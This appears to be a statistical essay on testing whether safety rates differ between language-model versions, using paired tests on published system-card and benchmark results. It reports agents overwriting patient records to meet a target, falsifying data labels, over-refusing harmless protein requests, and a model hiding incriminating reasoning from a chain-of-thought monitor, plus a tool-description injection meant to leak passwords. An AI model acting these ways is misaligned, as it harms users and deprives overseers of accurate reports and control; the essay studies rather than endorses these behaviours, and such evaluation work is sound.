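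On 400 prompts, the approaches give very different results. A one-sided test is still useful as a warning, because a significant increase in harmful answers is a reason to investigate whatever the margin. But if the test finds no significant increase, the true increase could still be large. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse. They publish standard errors, so readers can run a non-inferiority test themselves.

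They recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, which cut one large benchmark almost in half. This reduces the computation the test needs, with little loss of statistical power. But it also turns the same change in behaviour into a larger percentage-point difference, so a margin chosen for the full list no longer fits the shorter one.

### Choosing the margin

A 2-point margin is less strict when the base rate is low. From a base rate of 2.5%, it would let the harmful-response rate rise to 4.5%, nearly double, whereas from 50% it would allow a relative increase of only 4%.

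The alternative is a relative margin, which limits the rise to a share of the old rate. If the limit is one fifth, a rate of 2.5% may rise to 3.0%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points. A non-inferiority test with that margin would need about 5,600 prompts at the example's discordance rate, and somewhat more in practice because the old rate is itself an estimate.

The argument for an absolute margin is that it converts directly into a number of harmful answers. If a service receives a million harmful requests a day like those in the test, each extra percentage point means 10,000 more harmful answers a day. This works only when the test prompts resemble real use. If a developer has made the prompts deliberately hard, a percentage point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of harmful answers a day.

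On ordinary traffic, violations can be so rare that a margin of even one point is useless. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking answer the last message in a large sample of real conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would not violate the harassment policy. A 2-point increase would multiply the remaining 0.0466% more than fortyfold. Showing that the violation rate rose by no more than one fifth would take around 300,000 conversations, if the ratio of the discordance rate to the failure rate were the same as in the example. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for very large increases.

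A relative margin can also be too strict or too loose. It allows no increase from a rate of zero, but at a rate of 50%, a margin of one fifth would allow 10 more failures per 100 prompts. One reasonable compromise is to set both an absolute and a relative margin and apply the stricter one, with a small absolute allowance when the old rate is zero.

Statistics can't determine how much extra harm is acceptable. A team that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose a wide margin, so an outside evaluator or someone with the authority to delay the release should set it. They should set a separate margin for each type of harm, because a one-percentage-point increase in mild insults is less serious than the same increase in usable instructions for a weapon.

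*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It then repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points to check how much the choice mattered. Basing the margin on that gap suits a ranking of models, but the gap is weak evidence of how much harm is tolerable.

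If nobody set a margin in advance, an analyst can still report the largest increase that the data do not rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. In the 400-prompt example, the bound is about 1.5 points, which readers can compare with the largest increase they would accept.

Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each of five successive versions is 0.9 points worse than the last, each is within a 1-point margin of its predecessor, but the fifth is 4.5 points worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference model or limiting the total loss across the series.

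### A 3-point margin on refusals

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) applied an equivalence test to safety outcomes. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a smaller "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the main model then checks. A less safe draft model might influence the final answers. Kadadekar tested three pairs of Llama and Qwen models with a margin of 3 points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were on knowledge questions where both scores were perfect, so the standard error was zero and the formula could not be used.

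For harmful requests, the 3-point margin is too wide in two of the three pairs. Without speculative decoding, the main models refused 79%, 97% and 98% of 100 AdvBench requests. A 3-point rise in the share not refused would take it from 21% to 24% for the Llama model, but from 3% to 6% and from 2% to 5% for the Qwen models. A test with this margin could therefore pass a change that at least doubled a Qwen model's failure rate.

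The number of prompts is also small. Even if none of the 100 outcomes had changed, the data would barely rule out a 3-point rise in the failure rate. If speculative decoding caused new failures on 3% of prompts, a sample of 100 would still have a 4.8% chance of including none of them.

At least one reported equivalence result looks wrong. When Kadadekar changed the number format used in the calculations, one Qwen model's score on 120 jailbreak prompts moved by 2.7 points, and the paper marks this as equivalent within 3 points. For the 90% interval to end below 3, the standard error would have to be under 0.2 points, which would take about 7,900 prompts even if every discordant pair went the same way.

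The study's better evidence for its conclusion comes from comparing the outputs directly. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and used it in place of the ordinary one. All 4,006 outputs were identical, character for character. The harmful draft model therefore had no effect on those prompts with those settings, and showing this requires no equivalence margin. The result applies only at temperature zero, where the main model's check leaves almost no room for the draft to change the answer.

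### Equal rates that hide opposite changes

Even when the difference between two models' safety rates is exactly zero, the models can behave differently on many questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with per-question results. The median discordance rate, the share of questions on which the two models disagreed, was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference in scores of 2.2 percentage points.

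In 145 of these comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1, even though the outcome had changed on about a third of the questions.

Singh also tested each comparison for a difference and for equivalence within 2 points.

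| | Community versions of 2023-era models | Later versions from one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference (points) | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

A few comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. In both groups, most comparisons supported neither a claim of damage nor one of equivalence. Reading a non-significant result as "no change" would have been unjustified in the great majority of cases.

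Singh then examined published claims that compression made no meaningful difference. Of 17 claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documents, 16 met the criteria for the audit. None of these stated a margin in advance or came with question-by-question results for the tasks it concerned. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured score.

The claims may still be true. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's calculation, which had to assume typical discordance rates. That calculation somewhat underestimates the number of questions needed, because it uses the multiplier for a one-sided test. For MMLU it gives 2,164 questions, but with that many, two truly equal models have only about a 60% chance of passing both tests. An 80% chance requires about 3,000.

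These findings concern accuracy, and the factor of five may not apply to safety rates. If two versions each fail on 2.5% of prompts, they can disagree on at most 5%. But changes in opposite directions do cancel in safety data, as they did for Kaya's compressed Llama. Safety comparisons also need a declared margin and prompt-by-prompt results.

Cancellation is arguably a bigger problem for safety than for accuracy. A model that starts getting one mathematics question wrong and another right is about as useful as before. But a new refusal to write an insult does not make up for a new answer that helps someone build a weapon.

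Opposite changes can also cancel out across models. Gringras tested the six models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. They resisted it 33.8% of the time when used directly and 34.5% on average across direct use and the three scaffolds. But with the scaffold that splits a task into parts and then combines the answers, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

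## What can be tested when only two rates are published

Developers rarely publish b, the number of prompts on which only the old model fails, or c, the number on which only the new model fails. A reader usually has two percentages and perhaps the number of prompts. With all three figures, the reader can calculate b − c but can only set limits on b + c. Sometimes those limits are narrow enough to settle whether McNemar's test would give a significant result.

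### From two rates to a range of p-values

Suppose a developer reports harmful-response rates of 5.0% and 2.5% on 400 prompts. The old model failed on 20 prompts and the new one on 10. If both failed on s of the prompts, then only the old model failed on b = 20 − s and only the new one failed on c = 10 − s. The difference b − c is 10 whatever s is, but b + c is 30 − 2s. Since s can be anything from 0 to 10, b + c can range from 10 to 30.

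| Shared failures | Old model only | New model only | Discordant pairs | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 8 (Table One) | 12 | 2 | 14 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 0.052 |
| 1 (Table Two) | 19 | 9 | 28 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.099 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if at least five of the new model's ten failures were also failures of the old one. With the mid-p version, three are enough. The simple 95% interval for the improvement runs from 1.0 to 4.0 percentage points if all ten overlap, and from −0.2 to 5.2 if none do.

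The p-value always rises as the overlap shrinks, because the same net difference then comes from more disagreements. An analyst therefore needs to calculate only the two extremes:

1. Multiply each rate by the number of prompts to get two failure counts. If they add up to more than the number of prompts, use the counts of safe answers instead.
2. For the smallest possible p-value, assume that the overlap is complete. All the discordant pairs then go the same way, and for a difference of k prompts the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ.
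3. For the largest possible p-value, assume that there is no overlap, and run the exact McNemar test with the two counts as b and c.
4. If the largest p-value is below 0.05, the difference is significant under any overlap. If the smallest is 0.05 or more, it is significant under none. Otherwise the result is undetermined, and the analyst can report how many shared failures would make it significant.

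For example, if the old model failed on 20 prompts and the new model fails on 8 or fewer, the improvement is significant however much their failures overlap. If the new model fails on 9 to 14, significance depends on the overlap and cannot be determined from the two rates alone. If it fails on 15 or more, the improvement is not significant under any overlap, because the difference is fewer than six prompts.

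When failures are rare, the third step gives nearly the same result as a test that treats the models' answers as independent samples. If one model never fails, the two models have no failures in common, so the published rates are enough to run the exact test.

### Borrowing a discordance rate

An analyst can narrow an undetermined result by assuming that the two models disagree about as often as similar pairs of models do. Singh made this assumption to judge whether published claims about compressed models were based on enough questions, because none of the claims came with a discordance rate. For each claim, Singh used the median discordance rate of the comparisons, from the collection of 1,707, with the most similar compression method, number of bits and benchmark.

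Only one of the 11 claims that Singh could assess was based on too few questions. It came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, and was based on 1,838 questions. At the borrowed discordance rate of 13.0%, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would have needed 2,010. But 1,838 would have been enough at any rate below 11.9%, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the borrowed figure had rates that low.

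Singh therefore repeated every calculation with the first and third quartiles of the borrowed rates. The other ten claims passed throughout, but the GPTQ result changed within the range, so Singh treats it as unsettled. With the median alone, it would have looked like a clear failure. Singh reports adding this check after seeing the first results.

Discordance rates from accuracy tests do not transfer directly to safety tests. Singh's median of 12.0% is impossible in the 400-prompt example, where the rate must be between 2.5% and 7.5%. The item-level correlation is better to borrow because it depends less on how often the models fail. The improvement from 5.0% to 2.5% is significant if the correlation is at least 0.33.

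The correlations already described fall on both sides of that value. The counts from Mishra and colleagues imply an average correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.6, which would give a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.03. The correlation of 0.25 between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Scam2Prompt* would imply about four shared failures and a p-value of 0.052. The analyst should report the p-values for both correlations, along with the full range from 0.002 to 0.099. The most relevant correlation would come from the developer's previous update on the same test, but it may be too high if the new update targeted the old model's failures.

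### Three comparisons from 2026 system cards

The procedure gives a clear answer for these three comparisons, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

| Comparison, old model first | Failures | Possible discordant pairs | Exact p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, seriously misaligned actions | 73 and 34 of 54,218 | 39 to 107 | 4 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0002 | Under any overlap |
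| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, malicious computer tasks not refused | 41 and 14 of 224 | 27 to 55 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.0004 | Under any overlap |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, harmless election requests refused | 2 and 1 of 600 | 1 to 3 | 1 | Under none |

In the first comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce that step. An automatic monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

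The test assumes that the tasks are independent, and many of them may come from the same people or projects. Kaur gives the standard correction for this, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With 25 tasks per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.4. If the models shared no flags, dividing by the design effect would reduce χ² from 14.2 to 4.2. This is still above the 3.84 cutoff, so the result would remain significant even with this fairly strong clustering.

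The monitor is a more serious concern because it judged the models by their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be a drop in detection. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor caught Astra only 47% as often as Sol (34/73). That would be a large gap in detection, but the flag counts cannot rule it out.

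The second comparison comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The test has 112 harmful tasks for models that can operate a computer, and the refusal rate rose from 81.70% for Opus 4.8 to 93.75% for Opus 5. A rate of 81.70% would be 91.5 refusals out of 112, which is impossible if each task was answered once. Anthropic averaged results with and without extended thinking, so the rates fit 183 and 210 refusals out of 224 answers.

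A model's two answers to the same task, with and without thinking, are not independent. In the least favourable case, each model that failed a task failed it both with and without thinking, and the two models never failed the same task. Even then, a permutation test that swaps the model labels for whole tasks gives a p-value of about 0.013. The improvement on this type of task is therefore well supported, although Anthropic did not publish the paired results.

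The third comparison is between the same two versions on 300 harmless requests about elections, of which Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 refused 0.33% and Opus 5 refused 0.17%. The second rate would be half a request out of 300, so the rates must again cover two answers per request, or 2 and 1 refusals out of 600. The over-refusal rate therefore halved because of a difference of one answer. With only 3 refusals in total, the two versions can have disagreed on at most 3 of the 600 answers, which leaves little room for opposite changes to cancel.

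### When the number of prompts is missing

No test is possible when a developer publishes only the difference between two rates, because a test also requires the number of prompts and at least one of the rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists a text safety result 1.17 percentage points worse than that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and describes the two models as performing similarly. On 400 prompts, 1.17 points would be about five prompts, too few to be significant however much the two models' failures overlap. On 10,000 prompts, it would be 117 prompts, which would be significant under any overlap if Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate was 1%, but would depend on the overlap if that rate was 40%.

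Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of 0.10 points in text safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The test would need about 6,000 prompts for that change to equal six of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card uses the same format and mentions a slight regression in languages other than English.

Published error margins can partly replace a missing prompt count. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts in its main test of harmful requests, so McNemar's test cannot be run even for the greatest and least possible overlap between the two models' failures. Opus 5 handled 96.34% (± 0.16) of the requests harmlessly, down from 97.46% (± 0.13) for Opus 4.8. If those margins are standard errors, the paired standard error is at most their sum, 0.29 points. The drop of 1.12 points is nearly four times that, so it would be significant however much the failures overlap. But the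 test covers seven languages, and if the margins were calculated as though related prompts in different languages were independent, they are too small. If the correct margins were twice as large, significance would depend on the overlap.

A published rate sometimes implies a minimum number of runs. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces and published the rates of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, but not the number of tasks. With the default instructions on when to ask for approval, the overall rate was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With about 220 independent tasks, that difference would be significant however much the two models' harmful outcomes overlapped. One of Sol's rates for a single type of harm is 0.2%, which requires at least 400 runs. The improvement is therefore probably significant, unless those runs are repeats of far fewer tasks.

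Developers have rarely published exact counts. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one reported outcome across all nine had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes/no harm rate. None of the documents described the dependence between observations, which a reader would need to know to interpret that rate.

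Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Kaur points out that the 4 is a count of prompts, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful. That share is closer to what users experience.

Developers have since published more counts, such as the 34 and 73 flags, but these don't always form pairs. In the same system card, OpenAI describes a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. The difference is large for that one simulated task. But the runs can't be paired, because they are repeats of the task in unequal numbers, and they provide no evidence about how the models compare on other tasks.

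### Why rates from different releases may not form pairs

The bounds apply only if both rates come from the same prompts under the same conditions. If a reader takes the old model's rate from its own launch document and the new model's from a later one, the prompts or conditions may differ.

The two rates may come from different prompts. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for the release of Claude Sonnet 5, to keep up with new kinds of misuse. Singh found leaderboard entries in which a compressed model and its original had answered entirely different questions, which nobody could have noticed from the scores. In multi-turn tests, the prompts can differ even when the test has not changed, because a simulated user responds to what each model says. The two conversations soon diverge, so an analyst can pair them only by their starting scenario.

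Changing the grader can affect a score more than changing the model. When Singh rescored one language model's answers to a set of mathematics problems with a different rule for extracting the final answer from the text, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Changing how partial refusals were treated had a similar effect on Llama 2's over-refusal rate.

Sampling settings may also differ. Anthropic's API results for Opus 5 combine answers with and without thinking, but its claude.ai results include only answers with thinking, so the two rates cannot be paired.

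The old model may also have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports figures for the latest versions of earlier models, and these may differ from the figures published at launch. Two documents can therefore give different rates for what appears to be the same model.

Rounding is a problem when it hides the number of failures. A percentage given to one decimal place identifies the exact number on up to 1,000 prompts, but a whole percentage often does not. On 400 prompts, "5%" could mean 18 to 21 failures and "3%" could mean 10 to 13, so the net difference could be 5 to 11 prompts. The analyst then has to run the procedure for both the most and least favourable counts.

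A published rate may also not match the stated number of answers. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reports that Opus 5 refused 89.00% and Opus 4.8 refused 89.42%. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 610. Some answers may be missing, or the average may be weighted, and either would make the counts uncertain.

Rerunning the old model on the new test solves most of these problems, because every prompt then produces a pair of results. For the release of Opus 5, Anthropic substantially revised its test of how well models can run a social media influence campaign. It made the simulated platforms more realistic, refined the scoring and raised the number of runs at each difficulty level from three to eight. Earlier models' scores on the old test were no longer comparable, so Anthropic reported scores for Opus 4.8 on the new one.

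Rerunning requires access to the old model, which outside researchers may lose when a developer withdraws it. If the developer has updated the old model since launch, the comparison is with the updated version.

OpenAI and Anthropic rerun earlier models for many of the comparisons in their system cards, so they should be able to count the pairs. Singh notes that a file of question-by-question results for a benchmark of a few thousand questions takes up only a few megabytes. Developers may have good reasons not to release harmful prompts and answers, but they could publish the number of shared failures without revealing any of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the four-cell table lacks only the number of tasks on which both models were flagged.

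## How version-to-version safety differences fare under paired tests

No study appears to have counted how many of the reported safety differences between model versions remain statistically significant in a paired test. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. But paired tests need prompt-by-prompt results, which developers rarely release.

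The evidence comes from a few outside studies that gave successive versions of a model the same prompts. Four of them, covering 18 pairs of old and new versions, give enough detail for a paired analysis. Eight of the 18 differences remain significant after correction for multiple testing, and which eight depends on how the researchers define a safety failure.

### Nine families of AI agents

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent works on a simulated computer system. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 in the database qualify. Another 25 have a lab result just above the cut-off, and the agent can edit their records.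 MiniMax-M2.7 claimed without evidence that these results were data-entry errors and overwrote all 25.

Each scenario has two variants. One orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only makes clear that a lot depends on it. Each model ran once on each variant at temperature zero, which makes 80 runs. Four language models acted as judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20. They scored the runs from 0 to 5, and the median became the final score. A score of 3 or more means intentional misconduct, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs with such a score. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run scored at least 3.

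Li and colleagues tested 12 current models and the predecessors of nine of them. For each old–new pair, they calculated 95% intervals with a paired bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios.

| Old and new version | Misalignment rate | Change in rate (points) | Change in average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% to 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | +1.01 (0.59 to 1.45) |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% to 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | +0.33 (−0.04 to 0.74) |
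| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% to 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | −0.09 (−0.66 to 0.49) |
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% to 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | −0.13 (−0.61 to 0.36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% to 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.02) |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% to 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | −1.04 (−1.48 to −0.59) |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% to 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | −0.32 (−0.58 to −0.07) |
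| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max | 35.4% to 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | −0.31 (−0.88 to 0.28) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% to 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | −0.52 (−0.97 to −0.08) |

The misalignment rate rose in four families and fell in five, and Li and colleagues conclude that safety does not reliably improve from one generation to the next. Of the nine intervals, only those for Grok and GPT exclude zero, and both rates rose. Li and colleagues base their main claim about change over time on these two increases.

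On average severity, four families have intervals that exclude zero. Grok is significantly worse again, but GLM, MiniMax and Gemini are significantly better, and GPT's interval now includes zero. The overall direction also changes, with severity rising in only two families and falling in seven. The same runs therefore show three significant improvements and one significant deterioration on average severity, but two significant deteriorations and no significant improvement on the other measure.

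The two measures differ because the rate counts only runs that score 3 or higher. GLM's rate fell by about five points, but its average severity more than halved, from 1.96 to 0.92. Part of that drop must come from runs that scored below 3, in which the agent was negligent or considered misconduct without carrying it out. Even if every misaligned run by the old version had scored 5, those runs would contribute only 1.52 to its average, so lower-scoring runs contributed at least 0.44. For the new version, lower-scoring runs contributed at most 0.17, because every misaligned run scored at least 3.

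Li and colleagues name the misalignment rate as their primary measure because it shows whether an agent actually committed misconduct. Naming one measure in advance is the best protection against selective reporting here, since an analyst who chose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either two significant changes or four.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar dependence when comparing the security of code written by successive models. It measured the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is also secure. The gap was significantly narrower for Google's newest models when each model had 50 attempts at a task, but not when it had one. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in the middle versions but was narrower in the newest version than in the first. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the deterioration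 in between.

### Testing two of the comparisons by hand

ODCV-Bench's published tables give discordant counts for only two comparisons, both between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. These aren't successive versions, but the paired test works the same way.

| Smaller and larger model | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Net change (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 10 | 4 | +7.5 | 0.18 |
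| Qwen3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 1 | 13 | −15.0 | 0.002 |

In both comparisons, 14 of the 80 outcomes changed. For gpt-oss, the probability that 14 fair coin tosses produce four or fewer heads is (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001)/16,384, or 0.090, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.18. For Qwen, the probability of one or fewer heads is (1 + 14)/16,384, which doubles to 0.0018. Li and colleagues describe the gpt-oss result as a substantial regression because in 12.5% of runs the larger model was unsafe and the smaller one was safe. But four outcomes changed in the other direction, so chance could easily explain the difference.

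Both p-values are approximate because the two variants of a scenario are not independent. In the least favourable case for the Qwen result, 12 of the 13 improvements come in pairs from six scenarios, and the thirteenth shares a scenario with the one deterioration, so those two cancel. A permutation test that swaps the version labels of whole scenarios then gives a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so the improvement would still be significant. The gpt-oss p-value could rise or fall, depending on which changes share a scenario.

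### Correcting for nine tests

If none of the nine families had really changed, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁹). The published intervals are not adjusted for this. Correcting for it requires p-values, which an analyst can approximate from the intervals.

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. GPT's interval runs from 4.9 to 26.2 points, so its standard error is about 5.4 points. The estimated change is 2.74 times that, which gives a p-value of 0.0061. For Grok, the change is 3.80 standard errors and the p-value is 0.00014.

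The Holm correction, used earlier for the biomedical scenarios, keeps the chance of even one false positive among the nine tests at or below 5%. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. With nine tests, the thresholds are 0.0056, 0.0111, 0.0167 and so on up to 0.05.

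| Family | Uncorrected p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.00014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.0061 | 0.049 | 0.027 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Grok's deterioration remains clearly significant under both the Holm and Bonferroni corrections. GPT's is barely significant under Holm, and the simpler Bonferroni correction would give a p-value of 0.055. The other five families have uncorrected p-values of 0.19 or more.

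Small changes to the analysis would make the GPT result statistically insignificant. Using a t-distribution instead of a normal distribution, to account for having only 40 scenarios, raises the Holm-adjusted p-value to about 0.07.

The judging may also have favoured the older version slightly. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.5 off the panel for its own runs to prevent self-preference, while GPT-5.1 apparently had all four judges. When four judges split evenly, which three can't do, the median often falls below 3 and the run counts as safe. If GPT-5.5's own scores had counted, three of its 17 misaligned runs would have become safe, and the increase would have been about 11 points, too small to remain significant after the Holm correction. Rankings can also depend on the judge. Latif and colleagues found that a small open model looked safer than three commercial systems under one benchmark's own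 judge, but not under two other judges.

The same calculation for severity gives different counts.

| Significant changes among the nine families | Misalignment rate | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2 (Grok, GPT) | 4 (Grok, GLM, MiniMax, Gemini) |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2 (Grok, GPT) | 4 (Grok, GLM, MiniMax, Gemini) |
| Holm | 2 (Grok, GPT) | 2 (Grok, GLM) |
| Holm across all 18 tests | 1 (Grok) | 2 (Grok, GLM) |

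Gemini's severity result is so close to the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold that rounding in the published interval could change whether it counts as significant. The last row treats both measures as one set of tests, which is appropriate if an analyst would report a significant change in either.

Holm suits a public claim that a particular version is more or less safe, because even one false claim would matter. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who screens dozens of harm categories and will investigate every flagged one, because a few false alarms are acceptable.

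*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a significant difference among its 20 models with an overall test (p = 0.04), but no two models differed significantly after Tukey's correction for all 190 possible pairs. Every model was scored in the same ten safety domains, but the analysis ignored this pairing and treated the scores as independent samples, so large differences between domains counted as noise.

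### Three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* compares Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the same 141 requests for help with computational protein design. The requests form 47 sets of three, and those in a set share a task but differ in target: a harmless human protein, a borderline one from a dangerous microbe, or a "dual-use" one such as a toxin. Each version received every request five times, and three other language models judged whether it had refused.

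Cochran's Q, the extension of McNemar's test mentioned earlier, checks for any difference among three or more models:

Q = k(k − 1) × Σⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / Σᵢ Lᵢ(k − Lᵢ)

Here k is the number of models, Gⱼ is the number of refusals by model j, Ḡ is the average of those totals, and Lᵢ is the number of models that refuse prompt i. The numerator grows as the models' totals move apart. Prompts that all or none of the models refuse add nothing to the denominator, so the test ignores these concordant prompts, as McNemar's test does. If the models have the same refusal rate, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two models, Q equals McNemar's chi-square.

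*RefusalBench* matched the answers by prompt and run number, which gave 703 sets of three answers. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused equally often, and Opus 4.7 refused 111 more times than either. The three totals are therefore 37 below, 37 below and 74 above their average. The versions disagreed on 116 of the 703 sets, and each of these adds 2 to the denominator:

Q = 6 × (37² + 37² + 74²) / 232 = 212.43

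With two degrees of freedom, a test statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. McNemar tests on pairs of versions then show which versions differ.

| Versions | Only the newer refused | Only the older refused | Prompts changed, by majority of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 23, all towards refusal |

The counts of 112 and 1 overstate the evidence because they treat five answers to the same prompt as independent. Taking the majority vote for each prompt avoids this, and the 23 to 0 split still has an exact p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Dependence within the sets of three also hardly matters, because 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts come from different sets. These 21 concern harmless proteins, and each set contains only one such prompt.

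The new refusals are mostly over-refusals. The refusal rate on requests about harmless proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while all three versions refused every dual-use request. The cause may lie outside the model. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models were coded as citing safety policy, which *RefusalBench* describes as consistent with a filter that uses a few standard refusals.

For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the non-significant result is fairly good evidence that little changed. If the true disagreement rate on such prompts were above about 2%, a sample of 141 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no disagreements.

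### Coding agents and hidden traps

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvements. It tested coding agents on 212 software tasks with a built-in risk. In one, a tool's description contains an instruction to attach the agent's environment settings, including passwords, to a routine query. Automatic checks of files and server records determine whether the agent caused harm, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

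Each model used up to five harnesses, which are programs such as Claude Code that connect a model to files and tools. A task-harness combination counted as a failure if the agent caused harm in any of four runs. To compare versions, Feng and colleagues kept only the combinations in which both versions could reliably complete a harmless counterpart of the task. Otherwise, a model could look safe simply because it couldn't do the task.

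| Old and new version | Combinations | Only the old version failed | Only the new version failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | 812 | 310 | 5 | 86.0% to 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 719 | 227 | 7 | 56.1% to 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 812 | 77 to 92 | 14 to 26 | About 68% to 60% |

Feng and colleagues describe these changes without testing them, and do not give the discordant counts for GPT. The ranges in the table follow from other figures in the paper. Both GPT versions failed on 465 of the 812 matched combinations. GPT-5.5 failed on 557 of its 827 eligible combinations, and at most 15 of those failures can be outside the matched set. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 491 of its 824 eligible combinations, and at most 12 of those failures can be outside the matched set.

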